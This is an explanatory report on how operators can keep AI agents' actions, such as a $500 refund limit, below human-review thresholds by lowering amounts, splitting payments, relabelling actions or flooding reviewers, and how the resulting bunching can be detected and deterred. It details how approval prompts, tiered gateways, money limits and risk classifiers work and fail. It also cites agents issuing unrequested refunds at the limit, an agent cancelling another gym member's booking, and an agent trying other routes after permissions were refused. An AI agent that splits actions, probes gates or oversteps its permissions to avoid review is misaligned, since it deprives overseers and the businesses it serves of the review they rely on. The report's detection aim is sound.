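# How operators keep AI agent actions below review thresholds, and how this is detected and deterred

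## What a review threshold is and how its reading can be shaped

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. It can pay an invoice, send an email or delete a file, whereas a chatbot only produces text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that experts have no agreed definition, but they agree on the link to tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents the same way. Many agents act alone most of the time and wait for a person only when a number exceeds a set limit. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs human approval for a payment above a predefined amount. That amount is a review threshold, also called the line in this report.

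The operator is the company, team or person that configures the agent, runs it and supplies its inputs. Between the agent and the outside world stands a gate, the part of the software that lets an action through or holds it. The gate decides by comparing the threshold with a reading, which is the number or label that describes the action: an amount of money, a count, a category, a risk score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts several readings into one rule. The agent must hand the decision to a person if

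p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B,

where p is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, τ is the lowest acceptable confidence and B is the amount the agent may spend on its own. Confidence works in reverse here, since a low value triggers the review.

A person or system produces each of these readings by estimating the probability, assigning the action to a category or entering the cost. An operator who controls that step can change the reading without changing the action's purpose. Shaping means adjusting these inputs so that the reading falls below the threshold. Splitting is a form of shaping in which the operator divides one action into several smaller ones. Bankers call this structuring when customers break up cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit.

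AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends computing the risk reading with fixed rules that combine the type of action and the resource it touches with signals such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies. AWS warns against leaving the classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the request, because hostile text could persuade the model to mark the request as low-risk. Fixed rules prevent this, but they still depend on what the operator enters, so a request entered as $450 is assessed as a $450 request.

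### The $500 refund

For example, a retailer might hire a contractor to run its customer-service agent. The agent can issue refunds, and the retailer's staff must review any single refund over $500. The retailer pays the contractor a fee for each case the agent closes. The contractor is the operator, the refund amount is the reading, and $500 is the threshold.

When the gate holds a refund, the case stays open and the contractor is paid later. The contractor therefore benefits when refunds pass quickly, but the retailer loses the money if a refund should not have gone out.

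Suppose a customer claims $900 for a damaged order. The agent can request a $900 refund and wait for the retailer's staff to review it, or it can issue two $450 refunds a few minutes apart. If it splits the refund, the gate checks each $450 payment separately against the $500 threshold and passes both. Each refund is real, correctly entered, and within the rule as the retailer wrote it, but the retailer pays the $900 claim without having had a chance to review it.

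Commercial software already uses review thresholds. *Set up two-party approvals*, from the payments company Stripe, describes a rule that holds any refund above a chosen amount until a second person approves it.

### Why people do not review everything

The retailer could close the gap by having staff check every refund, but that is expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding about a banking customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable running costs, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for use of the model. The figure is second-hand and Pan expects it to differ elsewhere, but it suggests that checking an agent's work can cost more than using the model to do it.

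Sending every action to a person also makes the reviews worse, and AWS warns that it produces rubber-stamp approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that interrupts the reviewer five times with one that does so hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is tired and keeps clicking "Approve", so a malicious action late in the stream gets through. In this model, the safest policy is to escalate fewer than all actions. The result comes from modelling, not from tests with people, but incident records are consistent with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports in part to failures of user review. In 80 of them, the actions went through on automatic approval, a setting some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

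*Queue & AI* (2026) models the reviewer as a bottleneck, where each minute spent on one AI output delays everything queued behind it. In this model, the best policy is to let outputs with an estimated risk below a threshold π* pass without review, and to spend effort on the rest in proportion to the logarithm of their risk. The threshold rises as congestion does more harm, and falls as missed errors do more harm or reviews become more effective. By this reasoning, a retailer would benefit from raising its $500 threshold during the holiday rush, but this would also widen the range of refunds that nobody reviews.

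A threshold can therefore be a sensible way to allocate human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy, reserving human review for high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar ones, and limiting how many reviews each person handles. But this uses reviewers' attention well only if the reading separates risky actions from safe ones, and shaping the reading undermines that separation.

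### Who sets the line

The model's developer often sets a default threshold. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, which amounts to a threshold of zero. Users can relax this setting. Anthropic found that newer users used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent.

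The organisation that deploys the agent usually adds its own limits. AWS, for instance, lets each customer's risk policy determine whether a financial transaction needs one reviewer or several. Payment firms can set limits too. Stripe has default approval rules for refunds, payouts and transfers that agents initiate, but a business can change the conditions or delete the rules.

Legislators and regulators set thresholds for transactions, such as the $10,000 above which US banks must report cash dealings. Singapore's central bank has gone further by proposing a framework for authorising agents' actions before they execute. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that this framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

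Shaping depends mainly on how separate the party that sets the threshold is from the party that supplies the reading. In the refund example, they are two companies with a contract between them. They can also be separate within one company, though less so. For example, a finance department may set the limit while a support team with a target for closed cases configures the agent.

### Three ways to arrive just under $500

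A log entry for a $450 or $500 refund does not by itself show that anyone shaped it. If the contractor shaped such a refund against the $900 claim, the customer also receives the rest of the money, through a second refund or by some other route, and the retailer pays $900 without review.

The contractor may instead have adapted honestly. Perhaps the customer kept half the order and was owed only $450. Or the contractor may have told the agent to offer modest partial refunds on doubtful claims and to pass anything larger to the retailer's staff. In that case the contractor is responding to the threshold, but less money leaves without review, as the retailer intended.

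An action can also end up below a threshold without anyone intending it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated support desk with a limit of $500 per refund, where a user demanded $1,200 at once. The correct response was to pay nothing and escalate. Six models made ten attempts each. In nine of the 60 runs, the agent issued a $500 refund that nobody had requested, seven times with Qwen 3.5 and twice with Ministral 3. In a second version, separate specialist agents handled the work and no software checked the refund amount. The agent issued the unrequested $500 refund in six of those 60 runs, four of them with Claude Opus 4.7.

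These are small numbers from a simulation, and the researchers make the access-control product they were testing. The experiment still shows that an agent can settle at the limit without being told to. A retailer that found a row of $500 refunds in its log might suspect an innocent contractor.

Agents also look for other routes after a refusal. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described turning down several permission requests, and the agent then tried a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. This makes it easier to imagine an agent splitting a payment unprompted, although the account does not involve payment splitting.

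Intent can also be unclear. A contractor may notice that its agent tends to settle at $500, see that cases close faster, and leave the configuration alone. The contractor did not design the behaviour but now knowingly benefits from it. Whether this is shaping depends on whether leaving an input unchanged counts as adjusting it, and a retailer would be wise to specify that in the contract.

Later events often help to separate these cases. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) studied purchasing by Colombian public bodies, which may avoid an open tender if the estimated value is at or below a legal threshold. It found bunching, an unusual concentration of recorded values just below the threshold. Of the purchases bunched there, 46.2 per cent ended above the threshold, and Colombian law allows buyers to enlarge a contract by up to half after the award. Honest projects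 also overrun, so the figure does not prove that any particular buyer manipulated an estimate, but purchases that really were smaller should mostly have stayed small. The same check works for refunds, where a reviewer can see whether the customer later received more money for the same order.

### What researchers have measured

For AI agents, the most important measurement is whether operators' actions cluster below a review threshold. A limited search of preprints, news and the web up to October 2026 found no published measurement of this.

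Several works discuss related behavior, but none of them measures how often operators keep agent actions below review thresholds. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* lists "micro-structuring", many small transfers just under a limit, among the red flags for agents that handle money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, makes a sound conceptual argument that a series of individually valid payments can exceed what the user intended through repetition, fragmentation or timing. *FinVault* (2026), a simulated test of financial agents, includes a scenario in which an attacker tries to get the agent to split a large remittance. Both this scenario and the experiment by Stettler and colleagues test the agent's resistance rather than the operator's conduct.

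One reason for the gap is that related actions are hard to link using the available data. Anthropic examined 998,481 individual tool calls made through its public interface for developers, and estimated that 73 per cent came from agents with a human in the loop in some way. But it has no reliable way to join separate requests into one session, so two refunds of $450 would appear to it as two unrelated small actions. It also could not see any review in the customer's own systems. Retailers and payment firms are better placed to link the records, but those records are private.

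Banking, procurement and tax are the best substitutes for studying AI review thresholds because they have the same structure. A depositor, purchasing office or taxpayer reports a number, and crossing a threshold brings scrutiny or expense. For decades, economists have studied how people respond to such thresholds, using methods they developed largely on tax records.

The Colombian study shows how strong the response can be. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compared recorded values with a counterfactual distribution, which estimates how the values would be spread without the threshold. Just below the limit for the simplest purchasing procedure, they found 49,631 more purchases than expected, or 86 per cent of all purchases recorded within five per cent below the limit. Round numbers could not produce this cluster, because it moves each January when the thresholds change with the minimum wage.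 It also disappears when the researchers test the previous year's limit, and consulting contracts, which have no value limit, show no cluster.

The public also got a worse deal on purchases bunched below the separate, higher threshold for open tenders. These had 3.52 bidders on average, compared with 6.97 just above the threshold, and the discounts were 4.6 per cent instead of 8.7 per cent.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to agents. The size of the effect probably does not, because a Colombian buyer who crosses the lower threshold has to replace a five-day invitation with a procedure of several stages, whereas a contractor whose refund crosses $500 may wait an hour for someone to click a button. However, an agent's speed makes splitting easier. KPMG points out that automation can break activity into thousands of small steps around the clock, and splitting that would take a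 purchasing office weeks of paperwork takes an agent a few extra tool calls.

The older evidence also comes from public thresholds that apply to thousands of organizations for years. A retailer's $500 threshold is a private setting that an administrator can change in an afternoon, and an outside researcher would need the history of that setting to know where to look. Most of the older evidence concerns amounts of money, which an invoice or a bank statement can confirm, whereas a risk score or a category often has no such document to confirm it.

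The largest difference from procurement is that an agent enters the value. A purchasing officer who enters a value just under the limit has chosen it, while an agent's $500 refund may come from the contractor's instructions or from the model's own tendencies. However, agents run on written instructions and saved settings, so a retailer with a right to inspect them may find the contractor's intention in writing, whereas procurement researchers have had to infer it from the shape of a distribution.

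## How AI agent actions are sent to review in 2026

How an operator can keep an agent's actions below a review threshold depends on what the review gate measures. Four gate designs are common in 2026, and many products combine them.

| Gate | Reading | Who supplies the reading | What a refusal reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | The command, checked against a list of exceptions | The agent writes the command and the user writes the exceptions | One person's objection to one command |
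| Tiers by impact and reversibility | The category of the action | The organisation defines the categories, and the agent's request determines which one applies | Which kinds of action need approval |
| Money limit | An amount | The agent, from the operator's inputs | Roughly where the limit lies |
| Risk classifier | A model's judgement of the action in context | The user's messages, the agent's commands and sometimes facts that the software looks up | Often a written reason |

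### Asking before every action

The simplest gate stops the agent before each action and shows the user a prompt, unless the action matches the user's list of exceptions. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use an automated check instead (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

By June 2026, many users had already weakened the approval prompts. That month, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an exception for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed whole interpreters, which is almost as broad because an interpreter runs whatever code the agent gives it. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These users probably wanted fewer interruptions,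 but their exceptions have the same effect as raising the review threshold.

Users approve 97 per cent of the prompts they do see. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that people have stopped reading. To test whether people pay attention, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The check blocked 800 that testers had approved, testers refused six that the check had allowed, and both missed 110.

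Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have read less carefully than a developer protecting a live database would. Real sessions showed a similar difference, though this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

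People examine some requests much more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan shows the reviewer the whole task. Similarly, a single $900 refund request would show the retailer's staff the full size of the claim, whereas two $450 requests would hide it even if someone looked at both.

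A refusal at a prompt conveys little unless the user adds a reason. Refusals are so rare that an operator has little to gain by disguising a command. An operator who wants to avoid waiting at prompts can add exceptions instead, but these remain in a settings file where an auditor can find them.

### Tiers by impact and reversibility

Organisations can avoid most approval prompts by sorting actions in advance. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run without review, medium-risk actions run but staff are notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The organisation writes these tiers as rules, and a gateway outside the agent enforces them.

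When a review rule depends on an action's category, an operator may be able to get the same result through an action in a different category. Suppose a retailer requires approval for refunds but only a notification for store credit. A contractor could configure the retailer's agent to issue credit that the customer can exchange for cash. The rules would work as written, but staff would only be notified of a payment that they had meant to require approval for.

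When the gateway holds an action, AWS recommends giving the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done so far. The operator can influence the reasoning most easily, because the operator's instructions affect what the agent writes. The history is more useful for detecting splitting, since it would show an earlier $450 refund for the same order.

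AWS also recommends recording each decision with the reviewer's name, reasons and the time. These records help auditors, but an operator with access to them could learn which kinds of request reviewers refuse.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector*. The board dropped its June draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

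Singapore has the most detailed proposal. IMDA's January 2026 framework covers agents in general, and Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), published on 3 July, covers agents in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore wrote SAFR with banks and technology firms and calls it "an industry-developed framework" in its announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR applies to agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

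According to Baker McKenzie, SAFR's checkpoint blocks every action until the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the software must enforce the limits in each institution's own mandates and policies because agents act too quickly for people to intervene in practice.

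Checking every action covers those that a gate on only some tools would miss. However, the checkpoint starts from what the agent declares. If it assessed each declaration separately, splitting a payment in two would produce two acceptable declarations.

### Money limits

The amount of a payment is the easiest measure to compare with a review threshold. It is also fairly hard to misstate, because the amount that leaves the account has to match the amount in the request. But a large payment is easy to split into smaller ones that fall below the threshold, whereas someone would notice an agent deleting half a database one day and the other half the next.

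SC Media's *The API was built for applications* argues that financial firms should enforce transaction limits on their own servers and not rely on the customer's software to respect them. It describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI agent to book a gym class. The agent found that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. When he later asked to move up a waiting list, the agent cancelled another member's place, which it could do because the booking system did not check who was making the request.

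Approvals need similar protection. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* describes finance chiefs who tie each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account, and keep the approval system outside the agent. An agent approved to pay one supplier $900 then cannot send the money to another. These controls protect payments that a person has reviewed, but they do not stop an agent from splitting a payment to stay below the review threshold, so some systems also cap daily or monthly totals.

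An operator can also narrow down the limit by seeing which payments are held. If the gate holds a $520 refund and passes one for $480, the limit is between those amounts. The retailer's contractor would not need to do this, because the limit is probably in the contract.

### Classifiers that judge risk

A classifier is a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It assesses each action instead of applying a fixed limit, so its decisions depend on the information it receives.

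Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, pass immediately, as do actions covered by the user's narrow exceptions. Edits inside the project folder also pass, because the user can inspect them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. Auto mode suspends the user's broad exceptions for interpreters because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

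In the original design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the results that tools return, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic added this material in tests, the classifier became worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. The classifier caught the most violations when it saw only the commands, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

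The classifier's instructions are to judge a command by its effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier assesses the program. It treats several commands joined together as one action. Simple disguises therefore work less well against the classifier than against a list of forbidden words.

The check has two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the case more carefully. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the two together blocked 0.4 per cent. The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. In a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, adding it raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

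In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

This weakness matters for shaping because auto mode considers the user's words when it judges an action. Auto mode protects users from agents that do more than the users want. It offers less protection to a third party, such as the retailer, when the contractor is the user and can write instructions that make an action look authorised. An organisation can reduce this risk with Anthropic's "hard denies", which block certain actions even when a user asks for them.

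A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the instruction before the handover.

Anthropic has since expanded what the classifier can check. According to its August announcement, the software now looks up whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination. It also gives the classifier the current state of the project before a command that could erase unsaved changes. Neither fact depends on the agent's description. An equivalent check for refunds would look up the original order in the retailer's records and show that the customer had claimed $900.

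The added context seems to help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These included attacks that Anthropic had studied, but on a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks previously missed. An update to the announcement, dated 22 October 2026, extends auto mode as the default to most Claude apps.

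When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is available. The explanations make the classifier's mistakes less disruptive, because the agent can usually find another way to finish the task. However, an operator can also read them in the log to learn what the classifier blocks. An auditor can detect possible evasion by looking for a blocked action followed by a differently worded one with the same result.

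### A classifier that can open files

Cursor, the maker of a code editor with a built-in agent, gives its classifier more access by letting it open and search files in the user's workspace before deciding. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command to run a script may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. But reading files also exposes the classifier to text that the operator or an attacker may have written, a danger AWS warns about in using language models to assess risk.

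Most actions in Cursor skip the classifier because they are on an approved list or run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. The classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it assesses. It sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often continue with a narrower action or a different tool. The user is interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats. These early figures come from the week Cursor launched the feature, and they do not measure how many dangerous actions the classifier misses.

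Cursor also checked whether the classifier gave the same answer each time, and rewrote unclear instructions when it didn't. Gomes and McPeak give the example of a case that passes six times out of ten. If each attempt were independent, an agent that tried twice would have an 84 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.4² = 0.84). A fixed limit of $500 avoids this problem because it gives the same result for the same amount every time.

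### How many actions a person sees

Anthropic's February 2026 study gives the broadest estimate of how often people are involved. Anthropic sampled tool calls at random and had Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and judge what safeguards the agent had. About 80 per cent of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, so a gate that held only irreversible actions would send very few to review.

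The estimate that 73 per cent of calls had a human involved is probably too high, because the researchers checked Claude's judgements and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Humans were involved in 67 per cent of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest.

Like any other reading of the requests, the risk scores depend on the context in each request, so Claude could not tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated. The study also dates from before auto mode became the default, covers one company's models, and draws almost half its calls from software engineering.

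Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, which gives it a fuller picture of individual users. Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, intervening when necessary. Watching can catch an obvious mistake, but an observer has little reason to intervene in a series of ordinary-looking payments.

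The agent can also decide to stop and consult a person. About 11 per cent of the pauses Claude Code initiated were to obtain approval or confirmation, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In these cases, the agent's uncertainty determines whether it consults someone. An operator may be able to influence this too, for instance by telling the agent to avoid unnecessary questions.

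### How reviewer capacity sets the line

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan, an independent researcher, found in a simulation that reviewing fewer actions can be safer. He labelled 125 actions by coding agents, mostly difficult cases, as safe, needing approval or forbidden. He then had a language model label them in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. The right threshold for review therefore depends partly on who is judging, even when the operator is perfectly honest.

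The simulation assumes that a reviewer is completely reliable for the first C reviews and then gets steadily worse. After ℓ reviews, reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action at first, half of them by the 50th review, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Harm was lowest when the system sent this reviewer 64 per cent of actions. At that rate, 42 per cent of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57 per cent when the reviewer checked everything. With a capacity of 50, harm was lowest when the system sent 72 per cent of actions to review.

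Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, and that the personas are only a substitute for human reviewers. Anthropic's trial provides some of the missing evidence. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

The decline supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse as requests accumulate. However, even at the start of a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so they caught fewer than the 20 per cent he assumed an exhausted reviewer would catch. Reducing the number of prompts would therefore not have been enough. Staff who review refunds may do better, because an amount and an order history are easier to understand than a shell command.

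Review capacity may also fall over months. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people lose the skills they need for oversight when they leave more work to agents. The position paper draws largely on research into other kinds of automation. It recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them chances to practise the underlying work.

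A simplified version of the model in *Queue & AI* shows why congestion raises the threshold π*. Suppose an action has a probability π of being wrong and a missed error costs L. Reviewing it for r hours reduces the remaining risk to πe^(−κr), where κ represents the reviewer's skill. If an hour of attention costs c, the reviewer should minimise

cr + Lπe^(−κr).

The first moments of review reduce the expected loss at a rate of κLπ per hour and cost c per hour. Review is therefore worthwhile only when π is above

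π* = c / (κL).

If a missed error costs $500, an hour costs $60 and κ is 6, the threshold is 2 per cent. With a queue, the cost of an hour includes the delay to everyone waiting. If the delay raises the hourly cost to $120, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent, and a refund with a 3 per cent risk goes through unchecked.

Waiting times grow quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. In the model, they are proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), among other factors, where ρ is the share of capacity in use. This term rises from 4 when 80 per cent of capacity is in use to 9 at 90 per cent. These results concern the best use of reviewers' time, and real teams may respond differently.

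An operator who controls the number of requests could therefore weaken review without changing any reading. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time with 50 harmless actions. It failed until there were about 100 harmless actions when the system sent 26 per cent. Both results come from the same assumed fatigue curve.

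AWS recommends monitoring queue length and deciding in advance what happens when nobody responds. The system can pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. For the retailer, the safe default would be to keep holding the refund. If the system paid it automatically after an hour, a contractor could get a $900 refund by submitting it when the staff were too busy to review it.

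## When staying below the line pays

An operator has a reason to avoid review whenever avoiding it costs less than going through it. In the refund example, a review delays the contractor's fee, and the retailer's staff may refuse the refund. Let d be the cost of the delay, q the chance of refusal and F what the contractor loses if staff refuse. The expected cost of one review is then

c = d + qF.

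Suppose the delay costs $5, staff refuse one in five held refunds, and each refusal costs the contractor $50 in lost fees and time spent on an unhappy customer. Then c = $5 + 0.2 × $50 = $15. These figures are illustrative, like the others in the refund example.

### Lowering the reading

The contractor can enter a smaller refund and give the customer the rest by another route, such as store credit. This takes extra work, and some customers will complain. If it costs k for each dollar, lowering a refund of x dollars to $500 costs k(x − 500). The contractor gains if

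k(x − 500) < c, or x < 500 + c/k.

With c = $15 and k = $0.20, c/k is $75, so the contractor lowers every refund between $500 and $575. Lowering a $540 refund costs $8 and avoids a $15 review. Lowering a $600 refund would cost $20, so the contractor lets the retailer review it.

The contractor has no reason to go below $500, because a $500 refund already passes the gate and each further dollar cut from the refund costs another 20 cents. The log should show a surplus of refunds at $500, a gap between $500 and $575, and the usual number above that. If the contractor would otherwise have issued two refunds a month at each dollar amount in the gap, about 150 extra refunds a month appear at $500.

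The width of the gap equals the review cost, c, divided by the cost of lowering the amount by a dollar, k, so a retailer that measures the gap learns only the ratio of the two costs. A review cost of $30 and a lowering cost of 40 cents per dollar would produce the same $75 gap. The retailer can estimate c from its own waiting times, refusal rate and fees, and then calculate k. If it halved the contractor's review cost, the gap would shrink to $37.50.

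In practice, c differs between refunds. For a well-documented claim, review risks only a delay, so c is $5 and the contractor lowers the refund only if it is below $525. If staff would refuse a doubtful claim half the time, c is $30 and lowering the refund pays if it is below $650. A log that mixes the two should have the fewest refunds just above $500, with the number rising gradually at higher amounts. The refunds that remain just above the line would also be sounder than average, because the contractor has lowered the doubtful ones to below it. Staff who refuse few of the refunds they see could wrongly conclude that the contractor's refunds are generally sound.

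### Splitting and cheap automation

Splitting has a different cost. If the contractor divides a refund into n pieces, it has to process n − 1 more payments than before. At a cost of s for each extra payment, splitting pays while

(n − 1)s < c.

If an employee splits the refunds and each extra payment takes $10 of staff time, one extra payment costs less than the $15 review, but two cost more. The employee therefore splits refunds of up to $1,000 in two and leaves larger ones for review. If an agent makes each extra payment for 5 cents, splitting a refund into 300 pieces costs $14.95, still less than a review. At $500 each, those pieces total $150,000, far more than a retailer is likely to owe any customer.

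| Refund | Cost of review | Lowering to $500 | Splitting by staff | Splitting by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $540 | $15 | $8 | $10 | $0.05 |
| $900 | $15 | $80 | $10 | $0.05 |
| $1,400 | $15 | $180 | $20 | $0.10 |
| $5,000 | $15 | $900 | $90 | $0.45 |

Automation therefore removes the limit that staff time used to place on splitting. Lowering the reading is cheaper than splitting for refunds up to $550 when staff do the work, but with an agent, splitting is cheaper for any refund more than 25 cents above the line.

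Someone still has to write and test the agent's instructions. If that takes $200 of an engineer's time and each split saves $14.95, the contractor recovers the cost after 14 refunds. A contractor with three large refunds a year would not bother.

Faster reviews do little to discourage an agent from splitting, because the retailer would have to bring the cost of a review below 5 cents before a two-way split stopped paying off. This calculation leaves out the risk of getting caught, and penalties or random checks would add to the cost of both methods.

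Splitting also leaves a different trace. A refund that the contractor lowers appears in the log as one entry at $500 instead of one above the line, while a refund that it splits appears as at least two entries. Two equal halves of a refund between $500 and $1,000 fall between $250 and $500, so they need not form a spike at the line. The gap above the line is easier to see. With staff, the gap ends at $1,000, but with an agent it has no upper end, and the log may contain no refunds above $500.

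### A jump in cost or a change in slope

Economists use the term "notch" for a threshold where the total cost jumps. The $500 review threshold is a notch because a $500 refund costs the contractor nothing extra, while a $501 refund triggers a review that costs it $15. At a "kink", only the cost of each further dollar changes. The retailer could turn the threshold into a kink by replacing the review with a charge of 3 cents for every dollar above $500. A $501 refund would then cost the contractor 3 cents and a $575 refund $2.25. Lowering a refund costs the contractor 20 cents per dollar and would save it only 3, so it would not lower any refunds.

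A kink can still change behaviour if small adjustments are cheap. Suppose the first dollar of lowering costs almost nothing and each further dollar costs 0.2 cents more than the one before. With a charge of 3 cents per dollar above the line, the contractor would take about $15 off every refund at least $15 above it. Refunds between $500 and $515 would end up at $500, and a $600 refund would become $585. Lu, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching*, call those who move to the line bunchers and those who come down but stay above it shifters. The shifters fill the space the bunchers leave, so a kink produces a surplus at the line without a gap above it.

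Lu and colleagues studied a Chinese health insurance plan with a kink, in which patients paid 50 to 60 per cent of their outpatient costs up to an annual cap and the full cost beyond it. Spending clustered at the cap, and the cluster moved when the cap rose from 600 to 800 yuan between 2011 and 2012. The patient who cut back furthest to reach the cap gave up 174 yuan of care, or about 18 per cent. Those who would have spent well beyond it cut their visits from an estimated 15.7 a year to 6.7. Clinics filed the claims directly, so the researchers attribute the cluster to patients going without care rather than to false reporting. A kink can therefore have large effects when the slope changes sharply, and much of the effect may fall on people who cut back without coming down to the line.

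Pakistan's income tax allows a more direct comparison. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied a schedule in which crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. They found sharp clusters of taxpayers below the notches and gaps above them. In 2008 a reform let wage earners choose an alternative schedule that in effect replaced each notch with two kinks. The clusters and gaps at the old notches disappeared. Small surpluses of taxpayers appeared at some of the new kinks, but none of these surpluses was statistically significant.

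Kleven and Waseem also found a notch at the boundary of a category. Pakistan taxed people at the higher self-employed rates if at least half of their income came from self-employment, and an unusually large number of people reported a share just under half. The boundaries between an agent's review tiers are notches of the same kind.

Most review thresholds for agents are notches, since the gate either holds an action or lets it through. Operators therefore have a much stronger reason to adjust a reading near the line than they would if scrutiny increased gradually.

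### What the operator must know

To make this calculation, the contractor has to know where the line is, what the gate measures, and roughly what a review costs. It can find the line in its contract and learn the cost of a review from experience. What the gate measures may be harder to work out. Splitting refunds won't keep a contractor below the line if the gate adds up all payments on an order, and a risk score with many inputs may be hard to predict.

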